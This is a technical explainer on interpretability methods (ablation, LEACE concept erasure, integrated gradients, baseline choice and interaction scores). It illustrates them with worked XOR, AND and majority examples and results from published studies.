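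Loss also registers changes in confidence. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) trained image classifiers with a layer in which each chosen concept has its own axis. They shuffled a concept's values on its axis across test images and divided the new loss by the original one. A ratio near 1 means that the concept contributes little. The ratio for "airplane" was near 1 for recognising bedrooms and much higher for airfields. The ratio is undefined when the original loss is zero, as with an exact formula for XOR, and subtracting the original loss from the new one works better there.

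Like accuracy, loss measured against the true labels can hide dependence, because an ablation may correct some errors while causing others. Li and Janson avoid this by measuring the loss against the original model's predictions. Any change then counts as a loss, whether or not the original prediction was right.

### Removing one concept from XOR, AND and majority

The tables give the effect of setting A to 0 in each row, for models that have learned the rules exactly. Rows where A is already 0 cannot change.

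| A | B | XOR, before → after | Effect | AND, before → after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 → 0 | +1 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 → 1 | −1 | 1 → 0 | +1 |

| A | B | C | Majority, before → after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
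| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 → 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 → 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 |

If all rows are equally common, the averages are:

| Summary for concept A | XOR | AND | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Absolute average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Drop in accuracy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Absolute average where A is present | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The signed average for XOR is zero because the +1 and the −1 cancel. Someone relying on it would conclude that A doesn't matter, even though the model has learned the rule and the ablation was correct on every row. The absolute average and the drop in accuracy both show the dependence on A. They agree here because each model is right on every row before ablation, so every changed output is an error.

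The same cancellation gives XOR a zero weight in a linear regression. For independent concepts, the signed average under zero-ablation equals the concept's frequency times its regression weight in 0/1 coding. Averaging a trained non-linear model's signed effects therefore gives the linear score again, up to a scaling factor. The absolute average equals the frequency times the flip influence, which is why the last row of the table matches the flip influences of the three rules.

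The average effect of zero-ablating a concept depends on how often the concept appears, which matters when some concepts are more common than others. In an XOR whose concepts each appear in 10 per cent of examples, the average absolute change is 0.1, because zero-ablation does not change the other 90 per cent. This average measures how much the model's behaviour on the data depends on the concept. Averaging only over examples that contain the concept gives 1, which measures how much the concept matters when it occurs.

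Under zero-ablation, comparing the signed and absolute averages can show that a concept's effect depends on the rest of the input. If the absolute average is clearly larger than the size of the signed one, removing the concept raises the output on some examples and lowers it on others. The comparison doesn't work with the other replacements. When the concept is independent of the others, resampling it leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so the signed average is zero for every model. Mean ablation has the same problem with the product formulas for the three rules. With A set to 0.5, the AND formula AB outputs B/2, which gives effects of +1/2 and −1/2 in the two rows where B = 1. These cancel even though changing A from 0 to 1 never lowers the output of AND.

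Averaging absolute changes prevents noise from cancelling, so if every ablation disturbs the network slightly, even an irrelevant concept gets a positive score. We can estimate this background score by ablating something that should not matter, such as a random direction in the activations, and then compare the concept's score with it.

### Effects that single removals miss or count twice

Choosing a different average doesn't help when removing any one concept has no effect. When all three majority concepts are present, removing one leaves two, which is still a majority, but removing all three flips the output. The next table compares removing one concept with removing all of them, on the input where every concept is present.

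| Every concept present | XOR | AND | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing A alone | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Sum of the single effects | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Effect of removing all concepts | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Mueller discusses a simpler form of the problem, in which each cause is enough by itself. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. An OR label behaves the same way when both concepts are present. Neural networks may be prone to this because they contain much redundancy, and Mueller concludes that ablating one component at a time probably misses many that matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that most of BERT's 144 attention heads, units that pass information between words,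 contributed little when removed one by one. This is therefore weak evidence that the model could do without most of them together.

It is unclear how often such misses occur in large language models. Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet shown simultaneous causes of this kind in these models, and that causes in networks often add up, in which case removing any one of them has some effect. Researchers have observed a related problem where one component takes over when another is ablated. Ablating the active component and then testing the rest can reveal the backup.

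Mueller recommends adding concepts as well as removing them. This works for an OR label, because adding either concept to an input with neither turns the label on. It isn't enough for a majority label over three concepts, because adding one concept to an input with none changes nothing. Changing a single concept affects the majority label only when exactly one of the other two is present. This is true in half the rows of the truth table, but if the three concepts always occur together in the data, zero-ablating any one of them has no effect on any example. Finding the dependence then requires removing several concepts at once.

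When both concepts are present under the AND rule, removing either one turns the label off, so each has an effect of 1. Removing both also changes the output by only 1, so the individual effects add up to twice the total change. They correctly show that the label needs both concepts, but they can't be read as shares of the output. For XOR with both concepts present, the individual effects add up to −2, although removing both concepts changes nothing.

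### Erasing a concept from a network's activations

In the worked examples, each concept is a separate input. In a network that processes text or images, information about a concept usually spreads over many activations, so there is no single number to overwrite. Linear erasure changes the whole vector of activations at a layer so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the concept from it. The practitioner then runs the remaining layers on the changed activations and compares the outputs with the original ones.

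LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the concept better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced it, proves that this condition holds exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept. The proof covers all convex losses, including squared error and the loss of logistic regression. A linear classifier's average score for the examples that share a concept value is its score for their average vector, so if these vectors are equal, the average scores are too. With a convex loss, the variation around that average score cannot improve on a constant.

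Equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the concept and every activation. LEACE therefore removes the covariance:

erased x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x).

The matrix W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling before the subtraction. For a binary concept, LEACE removes at most one direction. If the activations are the values of two balanced, independent concepts, A and B, erasing A sets it to its average of 0.5 and leaves B unchanged, so LEACE is the same as mean ablation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds for the examples used to fit the eraser but may not hold for new ones.

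A smaller edit makes it easier to attribute the result to the concept. *LEACE* repeated an experiment that erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. An older method removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Anyone using the older method would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech.

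The paper also used LEACE to erase parts of speech from every layer of several language models, going from first to last and fitting each eraser to activations computed with the earlier erasers in place. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A rival method that makes larger changes raised it to 3.24. The random control is good evidence that the damage came from the particular directions erased, but it doesn't show that all the damage came from losing the concept. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting from word-piece frequencies alone would give a loss of 2.66, so the erasure probably also disrupted other computations.

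### What linear erasure leaves behind

XOR shows how a concept can survive linear erasure. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are balanced, independent and coded as −1 or +1, and a layer has the activations A, B and AB, where the product AB encodes their XOR. B and AB both have zero covariance with A, so erasing A with LEACE sets the A activation to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. No linear classifier can then predict A. But a later layer can recover A exactly by multiplying B by AB, because B² is always 1.

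The surviving product AB also distorts the measured effect of erasing A. The XOR label is −AB, so a linear output layer still predicts every label correctly after A is erased. Erasing A therefore appears to have no effect, although the label depends on A in every example. Erasing A at an earlier layer, before the network computes AB, would make the label unpredictable. The result depends on the layer as well as the method, and working through the layers from the first one avoids this failure.

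Non-linear probes can test whether any of the concept remains after erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that they can still recover an attribute after LEACE and similar methods. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also fits separate linear probes within each class of the label, and finds that a concept with little linear leakage overall can still leak within a class. In the example with B and AB, A equals B whenever the XOR label is false and −B whenever it is true, so a linear probe for A fails on all the examples together but succeeds perfectly within either class.

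In *LEACE*, erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions only slightly, from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The gap in how often it recognised women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations. The gap may have risen because LEACE equalises the average representations of women and men overall, but not within each profession, which is where the gap arises.

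Stronger erasure also removes useful information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, developed a method aimed at non-linear classifiers and traced how much useful information is lost as the erasure proceeds. In the XOR example, anyone who knows B and the label can work out A, so hiding A completely means losing information about B or about the label. An output change after such an erasure could come from either loss. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

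### Testing the estimates against known effects

A reference is needed to tell whether an ablation gives a good estimate of what happens when the concept itself changes. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds such references for text, using a causal model for each of three tasks: detecting a disease from a patient's description, screening job applicants and predicting violence against nurses. The causal model sets the concepts, and GPT-4o then writes a text from those concepts, a randomly chosen template and an invented persona.

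The researchers make a counterfactual by changing one concept, updating every concept that depends on it, and generating the text again with all the same random choices. The reference effect is the explained model's output for the new text minus its output for the original. Unlike most ablations, this difference includes indirect effects, such as the effect of gender through an applicant's education.

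Toker and colleagues score estimates in two ways. The error distance combines three measures of how far an estimate is from the reference, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the estimate correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on an output, and 1 is perfect. They tested LEACE only on disease detection, where erasing a symptom can reasonably stand for its absence, an interpretation that doesn't work for erasing "gender" or "occupation".

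The best method overall looks for three real texts that have the desired concept value and otherwise resemble the original, as measured by a network fine-tuned on the same task. The table compares it with LEACE on the three models that have results for both.

| Explained model | LEACE, error | Matching, error | LEACE, order | Matching, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
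| T5 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

Random guessing would give about 0.5 without ties, so LEACE did no better than chance for individual patients. Matching has an advantage on DeBERTa-v3 because the network that finds similar texts is a DeBERTa model trained on the same labels, but it also won clearly on the other two models. LEACE did somewhat better at ranking the seven symptoms by overall importance, ordering 12 to 14 of the 21 pairs correctly, depending on the model, but matching still ordered 17 to 19 correctly.

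Part of LEACE's error may arise because the reference compares a text that has a symptom with one that doesn't, while LEACE moves the activations to a point between the two. Later layers may also recover the symptom, or respond badly to activations that did not occur in training. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations, and one task with three models is a narrow test of erasure in general.

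The choice of reference can also change which method looks best. On CEBaB, the restaurant reviews that crowdworkers rewrote, asking a language model to edit the text gave better estimates than matching. On LIBERTy, the best matching method did better, with an average error of 0.34 compared with 0.55 for editing. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models edit short reviews much as people do, which helps the editing method when human edits are the reference. LIBERTy's references are exact only for its synthetic texts, although human annotators rated the plausibility of the counterfactuals at 4.44 out of 5 on average.

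Effects can cancel even in a benchmark with exact counterfactuals. To rank concepts by overall importance, Toker and colleagues average the signed effects of each change over the texts before taking absolute values. A balanced XOR concept would therefore get a reference importance of zero, and a method that correctly found it important would lose points. Their separate sensitivity score takes absolute values for each text before averaging, so it would detect the concept. By that score, changing a nurse's gender shifted the predictions of the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 by 1.31 on average, close to the 1.27 in the causal model. It shifted those of GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, by 0.59.

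## Integrated gradients along a path from a baseline

Ablation compares a model's output at two points, while integrated gradients (IG) uses the model's slopes at the points in between. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when one input increases slightly, and the gradient is the list of these slopes at one point. The gradient at the example itself can serve as a measure of importance. It takes a single calculation, and for a linear model it equals the weights.

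In a non-linear model, however, the slope can be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, gives an example with one input x. The output rises with x until both reach 1, then stays at 1. Going from x = 0 to x = 2 therefore changes the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 2 is zero. Trained classifiers often flatten out in this way, which researchers call saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots an image classifier's score for the correct class as a baseline image gradually turns into a photograph. The score rises early and then barely changes.

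*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) examines a network that represents XOR but saturates, so its output is flat at all four rows of the truth table. The gradient at each row is therefore zero, which would suggest that neither concept matters.

### The formula and its computation

IG follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and collects the slopes along the way. The attribution of concept i is

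IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where f is the model and ∂f/∂xᵢ is its slope with respect to concept i. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average slope along the line. A concept's attribution is therefore the distance it moves times the average slope on the way. In the example with one input, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

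The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in the output from the baseline to the input. This property is called completeness. It holds because, over a very short step along the path, the output changes by the sum of each concept's slope times its movement. Adding up one concept's terms over all the steps gives its attribution, and adding up every concept's terms gives the total change in the output.

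In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k = 1, …, m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output from the baseline to the input, and to add steps if the two differ.

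For AND, written as AB, with both concepts present and a baseline of zero, the slope for A at step k of m is k/m. The exact value for each concept is 0.5, but ten steps give 0.55 and twenty give 0.525. Taking the slope at the middle of each step, instead of at its end, gives exactly 0.5 in this case.

For the completeness check, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests judging the discrepancy against the size of the output, but an XOR with both concepts present has an output of zero, so the range of outputs is a better reference there. The check can also miss errors that cancel in the sum. For the model A² − B² with both concepts present, a single step gives attributions of +2 and −2, which add up to the correct total of 0, but the exact attributions are +1 and −1. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the individual attributions would expose the error.

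### The three rules from an all-zero baseline

IG needs a smooth function for each rule. The simplest choices are:

- XOR: A + B − 2AB
- AND: AB
- Majority: AB + AC + BC − 2ABC

Start from a baseline with no concepts and take the input where all of them are present. Every concept then equals α along the path and moves a distance of 1, so its attribution is simply its average slope. The slopes for A are:

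- XOR: 1 − 2B = 1 − 2α, which averages 1 − 1 = 0
- AND: B = α, which averages 1/2
- Majority: B + C − 2BC = 2α − 2α², which averages 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

The other concepts get the same values. The table compares them with the effect of removing one concept.

| Every concept present | XOR | AND | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output from the baseline | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| IG attribution of each concept | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
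| Effect of removing A alone | −1 | +1 | 0 |

For majority, IG detects a dependence that single ablation misses, because the path passes through points where one more concept makes a difference. For AND, its scores add up to the change in the output, unlike ablation's. For XOR, IG does worse than ablation because it gives both concepts a score of zero, even though removing either one flips the label. The output rises from 0 to 1/2 in the first half of the path and falls back to 0 in the second, so the slopes cancel within a single example.

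If only A is present, B stays at 0 along the whole path and the slope for A is always 1, so A gets an attribution of 1. B gets 0 because its value doesn't change, even though adding B would turn the label off.

This cancellation can hide a concept across a whole data set. Suppose A never occurs without B, so the data contain only examples with neither concept, B alone, or both. An XOR label is then true for B alone and false otherwise. From an all-zero baseline, A gets an attribution of zero in every example, even though it decides the label whenever B is present. Averaging the attributions therefore can't reveal that the label depends on A, but ablating A can.

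The zeros for XOR hold for any smooth function that treats A and B alike. Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG gives two inputs equal attributions if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values in both the baseline and the example. By completeness, the two attributions for XOR add up to 0, so both are 0. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for AND and 1/3 for majority. It applies to saturated networks as well as the formulas above, and to any other attribution method with the same two properties, including Shapley values.

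People disagree about whether completeness is worth this drawback. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post, defends IG as a way to measure connections inside networks. One objection to it was that attributions don't need completeness at all, and an author replied that without some such bound the numbers would hardly count as attributions. The XOR example suggests that the answer depends on what the attributions are for. When both concepts are present, the output is the same as at the baseline, so zero is a reasonable attribution if the aim is to divide up the change from the baseline, but it is wrong if the aim is to learn whether the output depends on A.

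Attributions also don't reveal whether concepts interact. When both concepts are present, each gets an attribution of 1/2 under AND and under the linear model A/2 + B/2. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) make this point in general in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. Janizek and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their XOR network, where IG gave identical attributions to the example with both concepts and the example with neither.

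### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines what the attributions explain; with an all-zero baseline, they explain why the output differs from the output with no concepts present. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for an object classifier. A near-zero score is not enough, because someone can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the classifier's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect it. For the three rules, an input of all zeros meets both conditions.

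The disadvantage is that IG gives no importance to any concept whose value equals the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal to a patient but gets no importance with an all-zero baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls the zero baseline "often pathological", partly because it does not separate values that matter to the model from values that merely differ from zero.

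A baseline of one half avoids this for binary concepts, because every concept then moves, whether it is present or absent. The XOR formula also outputs 1/2 there, midway between the classes. With both concepts present, A and B both go from 1/2 to 1. The slope for A is 1 − 2B = −α, which averages −1/2, and the distance is 1/2, so A gets −1/4. With A alone, B falls from 1/2 to 0, the slope for A is +α, and A gets +1/4. The full results are:

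| A | B | XOR label | IG for A | IG for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

Every attribution is now nonzero, and each row adds up to the label minus 1/2. A positive attribution means that the concept's current value, present or absent, raises the output. In the row where only A is present, B gets +1/4 because its absence helps make the label true.

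In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) give a more formal rule for choosing the baseline. They recommend the point closest to the example that lies within the range of the data and leaves the classifier undecided. They prefer the closest point because a path from further away may cross the boundary between the classes again, which mixes slopes from different parts of the boundary. In their tests on synthetic data, the closest baseline gave only positive attributions, while distant ones gave mixed signs. Those positive signs follow from the geometry of the method, so they are weak evidence that the attributions are more accurate.

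The rule is also ambiguous for XOR. The formula A + B − 2AB equals 1/2 wherever either concept equals 1/2, so the example with both concepts present has two closest points on the boundary. At one of them, A is 1/2 and B is 1, and IG from that baseline gives A an attribution of −1/2 and B an attribution of 0. At the other, the roles are reversed. The choice between these two equally good baselines therefore determines which concept appears to matter.

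An average can be unrealistic as a baseline, just as it can be as a replacement value in mean ablation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that even a path between two realistic states of a physical system may pass through physically meaningless states.

Another method, expected gradients, uses many real examples as baselines and averages the results. Take the XOR example with both concepts present and use each row of the truth table as a baseline. A's attribution is 0 from the baseline with neither concept, and also from the baselines with A alone and with both, because A does not change along those paths. The baseline with B alone gives −1, so the average is −1/4, the same as from a baseline of one half. For the three product formulas with balanced, independent concepts, expected gradients always gives the same attributions as a baseline of one half. Its main drawback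 is the amount of computation. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes expected gradients as effective against baseline bias but computationally demanding, and proposes a less demanding approximation.

An all-zero baseline is a reasonable start if zero clearly means absence, and it makes the attributions easy to explain. But it hides the effects of absent concepts, so the calculation is worth repeating with real examples as baselines. If a conclusion holds for only one baseline, researchers should state which one.

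### Models that agree on the truth table

IG gives the same attributions to two networks that have the same output for every possible input, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Networks that agree only on the truth table can get different attributions, because their outputs can differ at the intermediate inputs along the path.

The functions AB and AB² both match the AND table. With both concepts present and an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each concept for AB, but 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B for AB². *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives the general rule that each concept in a product of powers gets a share proportional to its exponent.

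For XOR, the function A + B − 2AB² has the correct truth table but isn't symmetric in A and B. When both concepts are present, integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline gives +1/3 to A and −1/3 to B, instead of zero to each. The function (A − B)² is symmetric and gives the usual zeros from that baseline. From a baseline of one half, however, it gives each concept 0 when the label is false and 1/2 when it is true, instead of the usual −1/4 and +1/4.

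The difference can even reverse which concept seems to matter. The function B + 3AB(A − B) equals B in every row, so A never affects the output on real data. With both concepts present and an all-zero baseline, the average slopes are

- for A: the average of 3(2AB − B²) = 3α², which is 1
- for B: the average of 1 + 3(A² − 2AB) = 1 − 3α², which is 0.

IG assigns all the attribution to the irrelevant concept and still passes the completeness check. This function is contrived, but a truth table does not rule it out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that training examples likewise do not constrain a trained network's slopes where a path leaves the data.

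Using real examples as baselines reduces the problem. If an input and a baseline differ in only one concept, then by completeness that concept's attribution equals the whole change in the output from replacing it, regardless of the function's values between the two points. With the four rows as baselines, (A − B)² gives the same attributions of −1/4 and +1/4 as the other XOR formula. For B + 3AB(A − B), the attribution of A falls from 1 to 1/4, which is still wrong. The remaining error comes from the all-zero baseline, where both concepts change at once.

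*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several alternative paths, including some that use a generative model to stay close to real data. The choice of path also affects the attributions in the worked examples. Under XOR, switching A on before B gives A an attribution of +1 and B an attribution of −1, and the reverse order swaps them.

The original argument for the straight path was that no other single path always treats symmetric inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since published counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims. They prove that other sets of conditions do single out IG within a class of methods. Such proofs are a reason to prefer IG for a given model and baseline, but they don't make the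 model's behaviour between real inputs any more meaningful.

A practical check is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. If the networks agree on every combination of concepts but their attributions differ, the differences come from regions the data do not cover.

### Averaging over examples

Scoring a concept for a whole data set requires combining its attributions. Positive and negative attributions can cancel in a signed average, as they do with ablation. Apollo Research therefore chose the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared attribution. The next table gives three averages for concept A when all rows are equally common.

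| Baseline | Average for A | XOR | AND | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | Signed | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| All zero | Absolute | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| All zero | Root mean square | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| One half | Signed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half | Absolute | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One half | Root mean square | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

With a baseline of one half, the signed average is zero for all three rules, as it is under resample ablation, so a zero doesn't distinguish XOR from the other two. With the all-zero baseline, the signed and absolute averages are equal because no attribution is negative. They are equal under XOR even though A's effect changes direction, because the example with both concepts present contributes 0 instead of −1.

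Neither the average absolute attribution nor the root mean square preserves completeness. The first is easier to interpret because it is the typical size of an attribution. The root mean square gives more weight to a few large attributions, which helps if a concept matters only in rare examples.

Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each attribution. Morasso and colleagues object that in medicine, for example, it matters whether a larger hippocampus moves a prediction towards Alzheimer's disease or away from it. Reporting signed and absolute averages together keeps the direction, and grouping the examples by the concept's value shows whether a positive attribution comes from the concept's presence or absence.

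### From inputs to concepts

The formulas so far take concepts as inputs. A network that takes pixels or words needs an extra step to express its output in terms of concepts. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) uses the direction that a linear probe finds for a concept and measures how much of the path-based attribution lies along it. This extends TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an older method that checks whether the output rises or falls when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction.

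They tested both methods on a network that classified bars as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, but colour was independent of orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. TCAV still found colour significant in two of three layers, while the path-based scores did not. The improvement may not come from the path alone, because TCAV counts only the signs of the slopes and the path-based method also uses their sizes. The path-based scores don't satisfy completeness, since they cover only the part of the change that lies along the concept's direction.

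A concept may not have a single direction, however. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replaced the linear probe with a non-linear network g that predicts the concept. For one concept, their score is

CG(x) = ∇g(x) · ∇f(x) / |∇g(x)|²,

where ∇g and ∇f are the gradients of the concept network and of the model. The formula takes the direction in which the concept increases fastest, scales the step so that the concept would rise by one unit at the current slope, and gives the resulting change in the model's output.

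Their synthetic test had two inputs, and each concept was a sine function of one of them. The target was 0.3633 times the first concept plus 0.2271 times the second, so these coefficients were the correct scores. Concept Gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, and linear concept vectors had 0.0347 to 0.0663, depending on the layer. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 0.06 for Concept Gradient and 0.19 for the best linear vector. The 0.19 error is large compared with the correct scores. Part of the gap may come from scale, because the linear method divides by the length of the concept vector rather than by its square.

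The test shows that a concept can be hard to read linearly even when its effect on the output is simple. It does not test interactions, because the target is the sum of the two concepts' contributions. Concept Gradient is also a slope at a single point, so saturation affects it. It would correctly give A a slope of +1 or −1 in A + B − 2AB, depending on B, but a slope near zero in the flat XOR network that Janizek and colleagues examined.

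Bai and colleagues also had to decide whether to score concepts separately or jointly. Suppose the output is x + y, and the two concepts are x and x + 0.1y. Their scores are 1 and about 1.09 when computed separately, but −9 and 10 when computed jointly, because changing the first concept while holding the second fixed requires a large opposite change in y. On bird photographs, the 30 concepts with the highest separate scores included 98 per cent of the concepts labelled as present, while the 30 with the highest joint scores included only 31 per cent. This comparison measures agreement with the image's labels, not whether the network used those concepts.

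*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, July 2026) applies IG to concept coordinates to explain why a network prefers one class to another. It approximates the activations in a late layer of an image classifier as a sum of ten concept directions, each with a coefficient of zero or more. The function it explains is the score for one class minus the score for the other. The baseline sets all ten coefficients to zero, which represents the absence of every concept.

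The contrast can change a concept's apparent role. One concept extracted from images of beagles had a strongly negative attribution when Visser and colleagues compared beagles with English foxhounds, so it favoured the foxhound. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts shifted the difference in scores more than removing random ones did. The researchers caution against relying on the exact sizes of the attributions, because the ten concepts only approximately reproduce the activations.

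These experiments probably provide little evidence about how IG handles interacting concepts. The concepts come from the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, a standard image network that normally ends in a linear layer. If only that layer follows, the difference in scores is a linear function of the coefficients, so it cannot contain an XOR between two of them, and IG gives the same result as setting each coefficient to zero one at a time. Applying the method to an earlier layer would allow interactions, but the choice of baseline would then matter more. Setting every coefficient to zero reconstructs an activation vector of all zeros, which the network may never produce on a real image.

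## Measuring the interaction between concepts directly

Ablation and integrated gradients can show that a model depends on a concept, but a single score per concept doesn't show which other concepts it interacts with. For example, with four balanced, independent concepts, one model could output (A XOR B) + (C XOR D) and another could output (A XOR C) + (B XOR D). In both models, changing any concept always changes the output by 1, and every linear weight is zero. A interacts with B in the first model and with C in the second, but its average score over the data is the same in both under every measure covered so far.

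An interaction can therefore make a score larger without the score identifying the concepts involved. Comparing signed and absolute averages has the same limit, because it can show that A's effect depends on the rest of the input but not on which part. To find which concept A interacts with, a practitioner has to vary two concepts together.

### The four-run test

The simplest test of a pair runs the model four times, with both concepts present, with each alone and with neither, while everything else stays fixed. The interaction score is

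I = f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither).

The interaction score equals the effect of adding A when B is present minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. If the two concepts contribute separately, these effects are equal and the score is zero.

| Output with | XOR | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
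| **Interaction score** | **−2** | **+1** | **−1** |

The score is positive when adding B raises the effect of A and negative when adding B lowers it. A negative score doesn't show whether the effect of A shrinks or changes direction. A model that outputs 2 whenever an OR label is true also scores −2, although adding a concept never lowers its output. The four outputs are therefore worth reporting along with the score.

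Anyone who has ablated A and B separately on an input that contains both needs only one more run, with both removed, to measure their interaction. The interaction score is the sum of the two single effects minus the effect of removing both.

The score also depends on whether the output is expressed as a probability or as log-odds. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) discusses a smooth version of AND in which the probability of a true label is a logistic function of β(A + B − 1.5). The log-odds are then a weighted sum of the concepts, so the four-run score in log-odds is zero for every β. In probabilities, the score is about 0.05 when β is 1, and it approaches +1 as β grows and the model approaches an exact AND. If noise instead flips an exact AND label 10 per cent of the time, the score in log-odds is about 4.4.

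Whether AND counts as an interaction may therefore depend on whether we use the model's probabilities or the scores behind them. XOR counts as one on either scale, because adding A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can make those effects equal.

### When a pair depends on a third concept

The four-run test can also miss interactions when its scores are averaged over the data. In a majority of three, the label is A AND B when C is absent, so the pair A and B scores +1. When C is present, the label is A OR B, and the pair scores −1. If C is present in half the examples, the average is zero for this pair and, by symmetry, for the other two, which would wrongly suggest that no two concepts in a majority rule interact.

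Averaging the absolute scores avoids the cancellation and gives 1. Another option is to run all eight combinations of the three concepts and subtract the pair score without C from the pair score with C. For majority, this three-way score is −1 − (+1) = −2. For the three-concept parity rule, the pair score is −2 without C and +2 with C, so the three-way score is +4.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use this parity rule to compare published pair scores. They prove that some extensions of Shapley values to pairs, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP, give every pair a score of zero. Others, including the Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give each pair a score of +1/4 or −1/4, which a reader could mistake for evidence of an interaction between two concepts. They stress that the proof concerns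 this rule and is not a general impossibility result.

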